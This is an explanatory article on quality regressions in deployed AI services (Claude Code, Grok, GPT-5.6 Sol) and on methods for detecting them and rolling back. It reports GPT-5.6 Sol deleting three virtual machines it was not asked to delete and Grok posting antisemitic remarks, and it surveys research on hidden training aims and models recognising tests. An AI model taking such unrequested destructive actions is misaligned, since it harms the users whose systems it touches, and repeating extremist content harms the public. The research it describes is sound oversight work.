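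InfoQ also quotes a comment by Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who wondered whether the flexibility of using three kinds of chip was worth the trouble. Using several kinds of chip complicates a rollback because "the previous version" of the serving system is several versions, one for each kind of chip, and each needs its own checks. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), illustrates the difficulty. On September 9, the company announced that it had resolved a fault in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, and three days later it added that the same fault had affected Opus 3.

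### Claude Code in 2026: three changes that looked like one decline

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained for about six weeks that the tool had become worse. The causes were faults in the software Anthropic had built around the model for Claude Code and two related products. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that these faults did not change the model's weights or affect developers who used Claude through the API.

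One of them was deliberate. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February with reasoning effort set to high, and the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. The company made medium the default on March 4 and explained the change in a message inside the program.

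Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting more visible, with notices at startup, and easier to change, but most people stayed on medium. On April 7 it raised the default again. As far as anyone knows, the tests had measured the trade-off correctly, but Anthropic had misjudged which side of it users cared about. It later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

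The second change contained an error. Claude keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation as it works so that it can see why it made a particular edit. Anthropic also stores recently processed text temporarily in a cache so that it does not have to process the whole conversation again for each new message. After an hour without activity, the text is no longer in the cache, and resuming the conversation becomes slow and expensive. On March 26, Anthropic released the change, which was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after such a break.

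Because of a bug, the program kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the reasons for what it had already done, and users saw it repeat itself, forget things and make odd choices of tools. A message sent while Claude was in the middle of a task could remove the reasoning from that task too. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working properly, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

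Anthropic did not publish a figure for how much the bug hurt Claude's work, but an OpenAI experiment gives some idea of what a model loses without its earlier reasoning. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which models play unfamiliar puzzle games and have to work out the rules. The standard test software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest part of the record when it became too long. With this software, the model scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old record instead of cutting it off, the same model scored 38.3% and needed about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI switched on both settings together for this comparison, so the reasoning may not account for the whole gain, and a puzzle game that depends on learning from earlier moves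 is an extreme case. Still, the gain is larger than many people would expect from a new model.

The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions left idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to find, one on Anthropic's internal servers and another that changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on April 10.

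The third change was a line in the system prompt. Because Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, Anthropic told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression, so Anthropic released the new prompt with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

The instruction also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so a programmer who noticed worse code on April 17 would not have fixed the fault by switching back to the older model. Because of the timing, though, the programmer would have had good reason to blame the new one.

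### Finding the cause among overlapping changes

Put on one calendar, the three changes gave Claude Code's users a different combination every week or two:

| Period in 2026 | Changes in force |
|---|---|
| March 4 to March 26 | Lower default effort |
| March 26 to April 7 | Lower default effort and the memory bug |
| April 7 to April 10 | Memory bug |
| April 10 to April 16 | None of the three |
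| April 16 to April 20 | Limit on the length of answers |

Individual users' experiences did not follow these dates exactly. The lower default did not affect people who had set the effort level by hand, and only those who left a session idle for over an hour ran into the memory bug. The fix for that bug came in a new version of the program, so people who had not updated presumably still had it. Together, the problems looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not reproduce them or distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback.

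Overlapping faults can also make a correct repair look like a failure. When Anthropic restored the higher effort level on April 7, a user with the memory bug would have found Claude as forgetful as before. If the company had judged the repair by whether complaints stopped, it might have concluded that the lower effort level had been harmless.

Anthropic found the prompt fault more systematically, through ablation. Engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of tests than before the release. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 when the prompt included the length limit. A drop that small can easily be chance, especially when only one of many tests shows it, but chance is less likely when it appears in both models. Anthropic removed the line in its April 20 release.

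Ablation is practical because it takes few tests. For a 20-line prompt, engineers test the full prompt and then test it with each line removed in turn, which takes 21 tests. Testing every combination of lines would take 2²⁰, or just over a million. Ablation works when one line does harm in the presence of the others, as in this case, where Anthropic found that the length limit hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes". It can fail when two lines each cause the same harm on their own, because removing either one leaves the other in place.

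Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, to keep measuring the effect of individual lines, and to make sure that an instruction written for one model reaches only that model. It also plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version, because employees testing new features had been running a slightly different one. Anthropic will give changes that might make Claude less capable a longer trial and release them gradually.

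The company also tested whether its automated code reviewer could have prevented the memory bug. Opus 4.7 found the error when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, though the engineers already knew which change to have the models review.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic rejected any suggestion that it had not been open about these problems, pointing out that its postmortem had documented the causes in full. The postmortem is unusually detailed, but Anthropic published it only after the last fault was gone. For most of the preceding weeks, users could not tell which of the changes, if any, had caused a bad answer.

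### Grok in July 2025: old instructions as the fault

In the two Claude incidents, an earlier version of the faulty part was safe to restore, or at least safer than the new one, but in the Grok incident old material caused the problem.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, 2025, xAI updated code that prepares requests for the Grok account on X, Musk's social network. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said the update had unexpectedly brought back "a set of deprecated instructions", which it had already retired. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, these instructions led Grok to copy the tone and context of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Grok made antisemitic remarks in public and called itself "MechaHitler".

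xAI noticed the behaviour on the morning of July 8. The update had been live for 16 hours when the company disabled the account, which would have been around three in the afternoon. It then deleted the retired code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

xAI blamed the instructions and not the underlying model. That is a fair account of what had changed, since the same model had behaved differently the day before. It is less convincing as a full explanation. An instruction to match the tone of a post does not require a chatbot to praise Hitler, and a model with more resistant training might have refused to go that far. The update explains why the behaviour began on July 7, while the weights help to explain why it became so extreme.

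Restoring the service exactly as it stood on the evening of July 7 would have removed the fault, but restoring older parts without checking their contents might have caused it. Anti-rollback gives phones some protection against this. Retired AI instructions are just text, so a program can send them to the model unless someone has built a comparable check. Companies that keep old prompts need to record why they withdrew each one and store them where the live service can't load them by accident.

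Publishing the prompt can help people outside the company find faults. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's public prompt to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), the engineer Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it and that xAI reverted it as soon as people pointed it out. But outsiders can miss a fault if the published text leaves out some of what the model receives. In July, an update elsewhere in the code introduced the harmful instructions.

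### Complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced similar complaints in 2026, and for some of them the cause is still unknown.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, along with a product called ChatGPT Work, and spent a day reading feedback. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI then admitted that "we didn't get everything quite right" (The Decoder, *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*). The reasoning settings that consumed the most usage had been too easy to select, so people reached their limits sooner than they expected. The redesigned desktop app made chats and projects hard to find. Some workflows in which several AI agents work together had regressed, and plugins and other features had bugs.

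OpenAI reset users' limits twice in one day and began adjusting the default settings. It also promised to put chats and projects back in the sidebar the following week, in a more familiar form. None of these partial reversals involved returning to GPT-5.5. Sottiaux confirmed that the multi-agent workflows had become worse but did not give a cause, which could have been the new model, its settings or the software that coordinates the agents.

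Another problem with GPT-5.6 Sol depended on both the model and its instructions. OpenAI's safety documentation describes a user who asked it to delete three named virtual machines. When the model could not find them, it deleted three others. OpenAI observed that this kind of behaviour could be more pronounced when the system prompt stressed persistence. A developer who moved such a prompt from an older model to GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore create a dangerous combination, even though the prompt and the model had each seemed acceptable separately.

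Later complaints were backed by less evidence. *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes GPT-5.6 Sol suddenly giving much worse answers, almost instantly, on tasks that used to take it some time. The writer mentions other users who had inspected technical data from their requests and claimed to see a smaller model answering. The writer could not independently verify this for their own account, and so does not claim that a smaller model handled every affected request.

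GPT-6 Astra drew the same suspicion within days of its release in September. Users in China seemed to be the most affected, and many believed that the service was sending their requests to cheaper models, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI着手修复GPT-6 Astra降智问题* (2026). The article suggests that a shortage of computing capacity was a likely cause. It also reports that OpenAI released a new version of its app on September 15, and that some users thought this reduced the problem without eliminating it. The article presents the release as the start of a repair but quotes no explanation from OpenAI. There is no confirmation that the model's performance declined, that routing caused a decline, or that the app update addressed it.

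Some users tried to find the cause with a web page that gives the model three random challenges. Models favour certain answers even when asked for random numbers, and the page compares the model's answers with the patterns of known GPT models. In principle, if a poor answer comes with the patterns of a smaller model, routing is a plausible cause. If the patterns are Astra's own, the problem is more likely to be in the settings, the prompt or the serving system. But different settings might also change the patterns, and three challenges are few, so one result is weak evidence.

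You can't tell from a drop in speed or quality which part of the system is responsible. In 2025, Anthropic's users also suspected that the company was saving money when demand was high. Anthropic flatly denied this and could show what had gone wrong. OpenAI could settle much of the argument about Astra by telling each user which model had answered and at what level of effort.

### Saving the whole configuration

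To be able to undo an update, an AI company has to save the whole configuration that produced the answers, not just the weights. In these incidents, the faults lay in routing rules, server settings, the code that picks the next token, a default effort level, the handling of earlier reasoning, and two system prompts, none of which a backup of the weights would have included.

A useful record would identify the exact weights and include the full text of every instruction the model receives, including any that other programs add. It would list the default settings and the rules for keeping, summarising and deleting earlier text. It would also include the routing rules, the version of the serving software and compiler for each kind of chip, and any experiments limited to some users. UN Regulation 156 already requires carmakers to keep comparable records.

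The record helps engineers diagnose a regression as well as recover from it. Suppose a company made 20 changes in a month and one of them caused a lasting regression. If it saved the configuration after each change, engineers can test the middle one, see whether the fault is already there, and keep halving the range that must contain the cause until they find it, which takes about five tests. This search works less well when faults come and go, as they did in Claude Code, because a good configuration in mid-April does not mean that all the earlier ones were good.

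The record would grow quickly because companies often change the serving system. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes work on load balancing, caching, low-level chip code and the software that manages the model's tools, some of which GPT-5.6 Sol did by itself. Most of the record would take up little storage compared with the weights. Most of the effort would go into testing that an old combination still runs on the current machines.

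A complete rollback also removes good changes, so it makes most sense as an emergency measure. Engineers can then put the harmless changes back one at a time. When they already know which part is at fault, they can revert only that part, as Anthropic did with the length limit, as long as they test the restored version with everything else now running.

The slower people are to notice faults, the further back the saved configurations need to go. On August 31, 2025, when the misrouting was at its worst, restoring the configuration from a week earlier would have removed the other two faults but still sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. To remove all three, Anthropic would have needed the configuration from August 4, which was almost four weeks old.

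## Experiments that compare an old model with a new one

A company that has kept an earlier configuration can send the same requests to it and the new one and compare the answers. In the two Claude incidents, Anthropic needed weeks to make sense of users' complaints, and a direct comparison can be much quicker. Researchers published many methods for such comparisons in 2025 and 2026. A few produce a yes-or-no result that could trigger a rollback, but most only help engineers decide where to look.

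### What the changed weights reveal

A firmware engineer can compare the source code of two versions line by line. If ten lines differ, a new fault probably comes from one of them. A company can also subtract a model's old weights from its new ones, but this produces billions of small, unlabelled differences. Because each weight affects answers to many kinds of request, and each answer depends on a vast number of weights, the differences don't show whether the model has become better at French or more inclined to flatter.

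The size of the weight differences is not much help either. According to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), models stay very close to their original weights after further training, even though that training can turn a program that only continues text into a chatbot.

It is also not enough to know what the company trained the model on. Researchers had already found that examples of insecure computer code could make a model behave badly in general, and that outdated names for birds could give it the persona of someone from the 19th century. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for more datasets that read like ordinary post-training data but produced a chosen behaviour that would surprise a person who had inspected them. They found 6,575 across eight behaviours,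 and many had the same effect on models of other families and sizes. This shows that careful people can read the training data and still not foresee what it will do, although a deliberate search cannot show how often a company would create such a dataset by accident.

### A better average with ten regressions

Engineers can instead measure behaviour on a fixed set of requests. Suppose a company tests two versions on the same 100 items. The old model gets 80 right and the new one 85, with these results on individual items:

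| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| **Old model wrong** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The average rises by five points, but the new model gets ten items wrong that the old model got right. These regressions are 10% of all items, or 12.5% of the old model's 80 correct answers. Published studies use both rates, so their figures are not always comparable.

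A rollback would recover the ten lost items and give up the fifteen gained ones. If all the items matter equally, the company should keep the new model. If the ten are questions about drug doses and the fifteen are crossword clues, it should probably roll back.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a drift statistic, which is the probability that two versions of a system give different outcomes on the same request:

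D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a random request of the kind the system receives, and g(x) is the type of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal, a referral to a person or permission for an action. The company estimates D from a fixed set of test requests. If outcomes are classed only as right or wrong, D in the example is 25%, because ten items changed in one direction and fifteen in the other.

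D does not record the direction of a change. An update that lost 25 items and gained none would have the same score. It also misses any change within an outcome type. If the types were "answered" and "refused", the sycophantic GPT-4o update might have scored close to zero, since it answered the same questions as the previous version, only with more praise. Abbas and colleagues accept these limits and recommend scoring correctness separately and using D to find the requests that someone should inspect.

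Some answers change between runs even when the model stays the same. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with published weights, on 25,282 questions. When they repeated the run with the same command, 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. When they changed the chips or the serving software but not the weights, up to 2.8% did. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding enough to change which word the model picks when two are nearly tied.

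The same Amazon researchers also tested compressed versions of the model, which store some of its numbers less precisely to save memory. One version changed the correctness of 8.7% of answers, but its score stayed the same. Another changed 9.0% and scored 0.79 points lower. A rollback rule based on D would have treated the two versions almost identically, although only the second was worse.

### Why small drops are hard to see

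Suppose an old model answers 80% of some kind of question correctly and a new model answers 77%. If a company tries each version on 100 different questions, the difference between the two scores will typically vary by about six points by chance, so the worse model will often look better.

To plan a larger test, the company first chooses two error rates. At the 5% significance level, the test reports a difference in 5% of cases when nothing has changed. With 80% power, it catches a real drop of the chosen size 80% of the time. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for the number of items:

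N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ drop²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, because luck alone produces a result more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time. A standard error is the typical size of the variation due to luck. The 0.84 comes from the 80% power, because about 80% of tests will cross the threshold if the true drop is 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The drop therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, and 2.80² is 7.84.

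The variance describes how much the result for one item varies. For an item that a model gets right with probability p, it is p × (1 − p). When each version answers its own separate items, the two variances add up:

- variance = 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 0.337
- N = 7.84 × 0.337 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,900 items for each version

The company can do much better by giving both versions the same items. A difficult question is usually difficult for both, so most of the luck in choosing questions cancels out. Only items on which exactly one version is right contribute to the difference. Suppose this happens on 10% of the items, with the new model losing 6.5% and gaining 3.5%. The variance is then 0.10 − 0.03², which is very close to 0.10:

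- N = 7.84 × 0.10 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 870 items, answered by both versions

The test now takes about 1,740 answers in total instead of 5,800. Smaller drops still require many more items, because the formula divides by the square of the drop. To detect a fall from 80% to 79% with the same disagreement, the company would need about 7,800 items. A fairly large test could therefore have detected the 3% drop that Anthropic eventually found in Claude Code, but a small one could easily have missed it.

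Kübler and colleagues use a test that counts only the disagreements. If the new model is no worse, each disagreement is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. On 870 items with 10% disagreement, a three-point drop would produce about 57 losses and 30 gains. The chance of at least 57 losses in 87 disagreements would be about 0.3% if the new model were no worse, so the company could be fairly confident that it was worse. In the earlier example of 100 items, ten losses and fifteen gains do not suggest a decline in the average.

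Their test flagged none of the four reruns with unchanged weights. It did flag a drop of only 0.3 points in a larger Llama model, on about 20,000 questions. This was partly luck, since by their formula a test of that size would miss such a drop about a third of the time. The test also flagged a much larger drop in a compressed model, which scored 18% where the original scored 57%. The researchers suspected a bug in the serving software because the same compressed model did far better in another program. A paired test can therefore catch faults in the serving system as well as in the weights, if engineers run it on the system that serves the public.

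Engineers can also compare models using fewer questions. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times with some randomness and removed the questions that it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved a test of 12,032 questions but kept more than 85% of those that changed between right and wrong when the researchers compressed the model. The shorter test would not measure a model's overall ability well, and it could miss an unusual fault in questions that the original model always got right.

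Many published comparisons are too small to support the conclusions people draw from them. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons between five open models on four tests. Eleven had too few items to detect, with 80% power, a difference of the size shown, including every comparison with a difference of two points or less. In a ranking of ten models on 12,032 questions, four of the nine pairs of adjacent models also fell short of this standard. The number rose to six after he allowed for the fact that errors on questions about the same subject tend to occur together.

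Testing a new model every day after release makes it more likely that chance alone will cause a false alarm at some point. Kotawala found that a threshold that stays valid however often someone checks the results roughly doubled the number of test items required. An automatic rollback would need this stricter threshold or a fixed schedule of tests.

### Predicting which answers will get worse

A paired test needs items with known answers, but most questions sent to a live service come without one. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (August 2026), Sheng and Lu investigated whether anything in the models' calculations could identify a likely regression without the correct answer.

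They studied six updates to open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. Five were ordinary updates between models of 7 to 9 billion weights. They treated the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a special case because the new model was so much stronger. They tested each pair on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. For the five ordinary updates, the ranges were:

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy, in points | Share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong |
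|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA (difficult science) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH (competition maths) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but all 30 contained regressions. The high regression rates on GPQA are less alarming than they look because the models scored little better than the 25% they would get by guessing, so many of the old model's correct answers were probably lucky. The models also answered the multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, whereas current chatbots usually reason before answering hard questions.

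These results also increase the sample size needed. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose by about two points, but on about 26% of the questions one version was right and the other wrong. At that rate of disagreement, a company would need around 2,300 shared items instead of 870 to detect a three-point drop.

Sheng and Lu compared several warning signals. The simplest was the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer. Others measured how much the two versions differed in their ratings of the same text or in their internal calculations. The researchers scored each signal by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen regression as riskier than a randomly chosen item that the new model still got right. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

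On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored between 0.82 and 0.85. It did worse on mathematics and programming, and fell to 0.42 for one update on HumanEval. Confidence may be less reliable for programming because a program can look fluent and still contain one wrong line. Comparing the versions helped most often on competition mathematics and programming, but no signal was best for every task or update, and combining signals rarely improved on the best one.

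Those scores cover only items that the old model had answered correctly, which a live service could not identify without knowing the answers. When Sheng and Lu included all items, the score for confidence on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. Scores for some comparisons between versions fell less. On MBPP, for example, one fell only from 0.74 to 0.72 for the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1.

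### Sending only some requests to the old model

A phone runs one system at a time, but an AI company can run two models and choose between them for each request. Sheng and Lu used their signals to try selective fallback, in which the service sends the requests with the highest risk of regression to the old model and everything else to the new one. They allowed 10% of requests to go to the old model and reported three cases:

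| Update and benchmark | Regressions avoided, comparing versions | Regressions avoided, using confidence | Change in accuracy, comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, MBPP | 30.8% | 15.4% | None |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Sending a random 10% to the old model would avoid about 10% of the regressions, so in each case at least one signal did considerably better than chance. But overall accuracy hardly improved, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. Even the best result, a gain of 1.8 points on HumanEval, amounts to only about three of its 164 problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, while a company would have to choose them before.

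The method also adds to running costs, because the old model must stay in service and a signal that compares versions requires both models to process each request. Selective fallback makes more sense when engineers already know which kind of request the new model handles worse. They could then send those requests to the old model while they repair the new one, without having to predict individual failures.

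### Model versions that grade search results

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (October 2026), Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab tested language models on grading how well a passage answers a search query. Search engine developers need these grades. People used to do the grading, but companies increasingly give it to language models, which can do it more cheaply.

The researchers used queries and passages that people had already graded from 0 to 3. They tested 23 model versions in six product lines: Gemini Flash, Gemini Flash Lite, GPT Mini, GPT Nano, Qwen and Llama. Within each line they kept the instructions the same and changed only the model. With one set of instructions, UMBRELA, the model grades the passage directly. With the other, EXAM, it checks the passage against a list of questions, and the grade is derived from the results. The researchers counted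 a regression when the older version gave a passage exactly the same grade as the human and the newer version did not.

With UMBRELA, regression rates ranged from 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash to 28.0% between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. Yu and colleagues describe these rates as shares of the older model's correct grades, but their accuracy figures are consistent only with shares of all passages. GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade on about 58% of passages and GPT-5 Mini on about 37%, a fall of 21 points. Losing 28% of GPT-4o Mini's correct grades would lower accuracy by at most 16 points. If the rates are shares of all passages, GPT-5 Mini misgraded nearly half of the passages that GPT-4o Mini had graded correctly.

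With the other instructions, EXAM, the same update improved the match with human grades from 39% to 45% on one dataset and by about one point on the other, and regressions fell to 11.5%. A single verdict on whether GPT-5 Mini was worse would therefore have been wrong for one of the two uses.

Yu and colleagues also measured the effect of reverting to the older model. Updating from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 caused regressions on 6.7% of passages, but reverting caused them on 21.8%. A company that reverted would have lost more than three times as many correct grades as it regained.

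To look for causes, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models. With UMBRELA, it attributed 31% of the regressions to fixation on one detail of the passage. With EXAM, it found that in 18% of cases the newer model had reasoned soundly but then given a grade that contradicted its reasoning. The analysis relies on one of the models under study, although the researchers checked 50 of its verdicts and found them reasonable. If such contradictions are common, clearer instructions might fix some regressions without a rollback.

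The results also matter for tests of other models, because companies often use a language model to grade a new version's answers. If they update the grader at the same time, a change in the score may come from the grader.

### Automatic descriptions of changed behaviour

All of these tests measure something a person thought of in advance. Model diffing looks for differences between two models without a fixed list of things to check. In one form, a language model reads both versions' answers and describes how they differ.

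In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 real user requests to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their program grouped the differences it detected, summarised each group in a sentence and tested the sentences on 500 other requests. It found changes that Google had not documented. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and mathematical notation in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. The researchers confirmed both changes by searching the text for the relevant symbols.

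They also tried the method on a model from an earlier study that three of them had co-written. That model had learned in training to assume, without saying so, that the user was a woman. The program did not detect this. It correctly reported that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, but that was a side effect of the training. Few of the 1,000 requests could have revealed the assumption.

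An investigator that writes its own requests might find more differences. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a language model that questions two others for up to ten rounds and forms theories about how they differ. The agent is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. It found several differences that few people would have thought to test for. When asked for a story about a brave person in some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the character's gender and name. In other comparisons, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm.

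When both models were the same, the agent usually reported no difference, although it raised some false alarms. It was better at identifying a changed behaviour than at working out when the behaviour occurred. It also failed to find the assumption about the user's gender, even though it could choose its own questions.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, put more effort into preventing false alarms. One model reads some of the answers and proposes a description of how the versions differ. Another model then scores how well each of a new set of answers fits the description, without being told which version wrote it. The researchers keep the description only if the scores reliably separate the versions, and they apply a correction that aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the descriptions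 accepted.

They tested this by secretly instructing a model to adopt each of 36 personas, four times each. In all 144 runs, at least one accepted description matched the persona. An explicit persona is easier to spot than most effects of an update, but the method also found unexpected changes after real modifications, such as training a model to reason or to forget something. On one set of requests, it accepted 108 of 135 proposed differences for a model retrained on reasoning, but only 41 for a model edited to change particular facts. A company could use such counts as a rough guide to how widely an update changed behaviour.

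### Comparing internal features

Engineers may still be able to find a changed behaviour inside the model even if it rarely shows in the answers. As a model processes text, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers can train a smaller network to break these into features, patterns that often match a recognisable idea, such as a country or a refusal. A crosscoder is a network that learns a common set of features for two models. A feature that matters in one model and hardly at all in the other may be something that changed. Engineers can test this by strengthening or weakening the feature and checking how the answers change.

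In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied the method to models from different companies. Without specifying in advance what to look for, they found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, one in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for claims of American superiority, and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text.

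The researchers redesigned the crosscoder to find more of the features that exist in only one model. In an artificial test with known answers, it found more of them but usually raised more false alarms. The researchers argue that this is a good trade for a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one. It would be a bad trade for an automatic rollback, because each false alarm would take a good model away from its users.

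Jiralerspong and Bricken also suggest that model diffing could have flagged the sycophantic GPT-4o update before release. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and GPT-4o would have been a difficult case for their version of the method. The update's predecessor was already somewhat sycophantic, so both models probably had the relevant features. Engineers would have needed to notice a feature becoming stronger rather than find one that exists in only one model.

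Other recent methods look for smaller changes of this kind. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier crosscoders struggled when training had altered only a narrow behaviour. Its version prioritises whatever differs between the two models. It isolated the features responsible for the changed behaviour in ten test models, including some that researchers had trained to treat false claims as true. *Diff Mining* (2026) is simpler and compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next token. These can shift even when the models' answers look the same and the text is unrelated to the changed behaviour. The method identified hidden training aims in some cases where an earlier method had failed. In both studies the researchers knew what there was to find, whereas a company examining its own update would not.

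The tools can also show differences that do not exist between the models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an artificial example with 700 known concepts and a crosscoder with 1,024 features. The features that seemed unique to one model had a distinctive pattern of activity. This pattern disappeared in a version with 450 concepts and 4,096 features, so it came at least partly from how the researchers had trained the tool. A second review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), discusses a related problem, how to tell whether a feature in an updated model comes from the update. One remedy is to retrain the tool in stages, changing the data and the model separately.

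Companies already use some of this work on real models. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic compared versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during its training to track how the model came to recognise that it was being tested. This was an investigation in which people interpreted the result.

### Which findings could trigger a rollback

A paired test on fixed items is the best candidate for an automatic rollback trigger, because it gives a definite answer and engineers can set its false alarm rate in advance. They also need to set the smallest loss that would justify a rollback, because with enough items the test will detect a drop of 0.3 points, and few companies would want to undo a whole update for that. The most serious kinds of failure need separate tests with stricter limits, since gains elsewhere could hide them in an average. When a single critical item fails, engineers should run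 it many times on both versions before acting, because even an unchanged model gets some items wrong on one run and right on the next.

The drift statistic is not enough to trigger a rollback because it counts improvements as well as losses. However, a sudden rise is a good reason to stop sending the new version to more users while someone reads the changed answers. The signals that Sheng and Lu studied are even less reliable because a company cannot tell in advance which one will work for a given update.

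Model diffing should not trigger a rollback by itself. Many of the differences it finds are harmless, such as more tables or a favourite name for heroes, and some are not real. It is useful for finding behaviour that fixed tests miss, and a gap of this kind let the April 2025 update to GPT-4o pass OpenAI's checks. Engineers can then test for the reported difference. If a diffing program reports that the new model praises bad business plans more often, they can give both versions the same several hundred bad plans, count how often each praises them, and revert if the increase exceeds a limit set beforehand.

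## Developers who build on a model: pinned versions and fine-tunes

Many companies sell products that send their customers' requests to a model run by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. These developers can compare an old model with a new one just as the provider can, but they have no copy of the weights to restore. To go back to the old model, they put its name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, in each request. The provider has agreed to keep serving that model for a while, but once it stops, developers cannot go back, even if they saved their own code.

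### How long a name lasts

A pinned version's name always refers to the same model, but some other names are reassigned as new models come out. Google uses the name gemini-flash-latest for the newest Flash release and emails developers two weeks before changing which model it refers to. The newest release may be unfinished, as in January 2026, when Google switched the name to a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash.

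Developers can't always tell whether the end of a dated model version also applies to the undated name. When OpenAI announced the end of gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, a developer asked in *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, whether gpt-5-mini would remain available. OpenAI lists both as ending on December 11, 2026.

The providers also differ in how much warning they give and in what happens afterwards:

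| Provider | Minimum notice | A request after the model's last day |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, as little as about two weeks for previews | Fails |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Fails |
| Google (Gemini API) | Two weeks for previews | Fails, or goes to a newer model |

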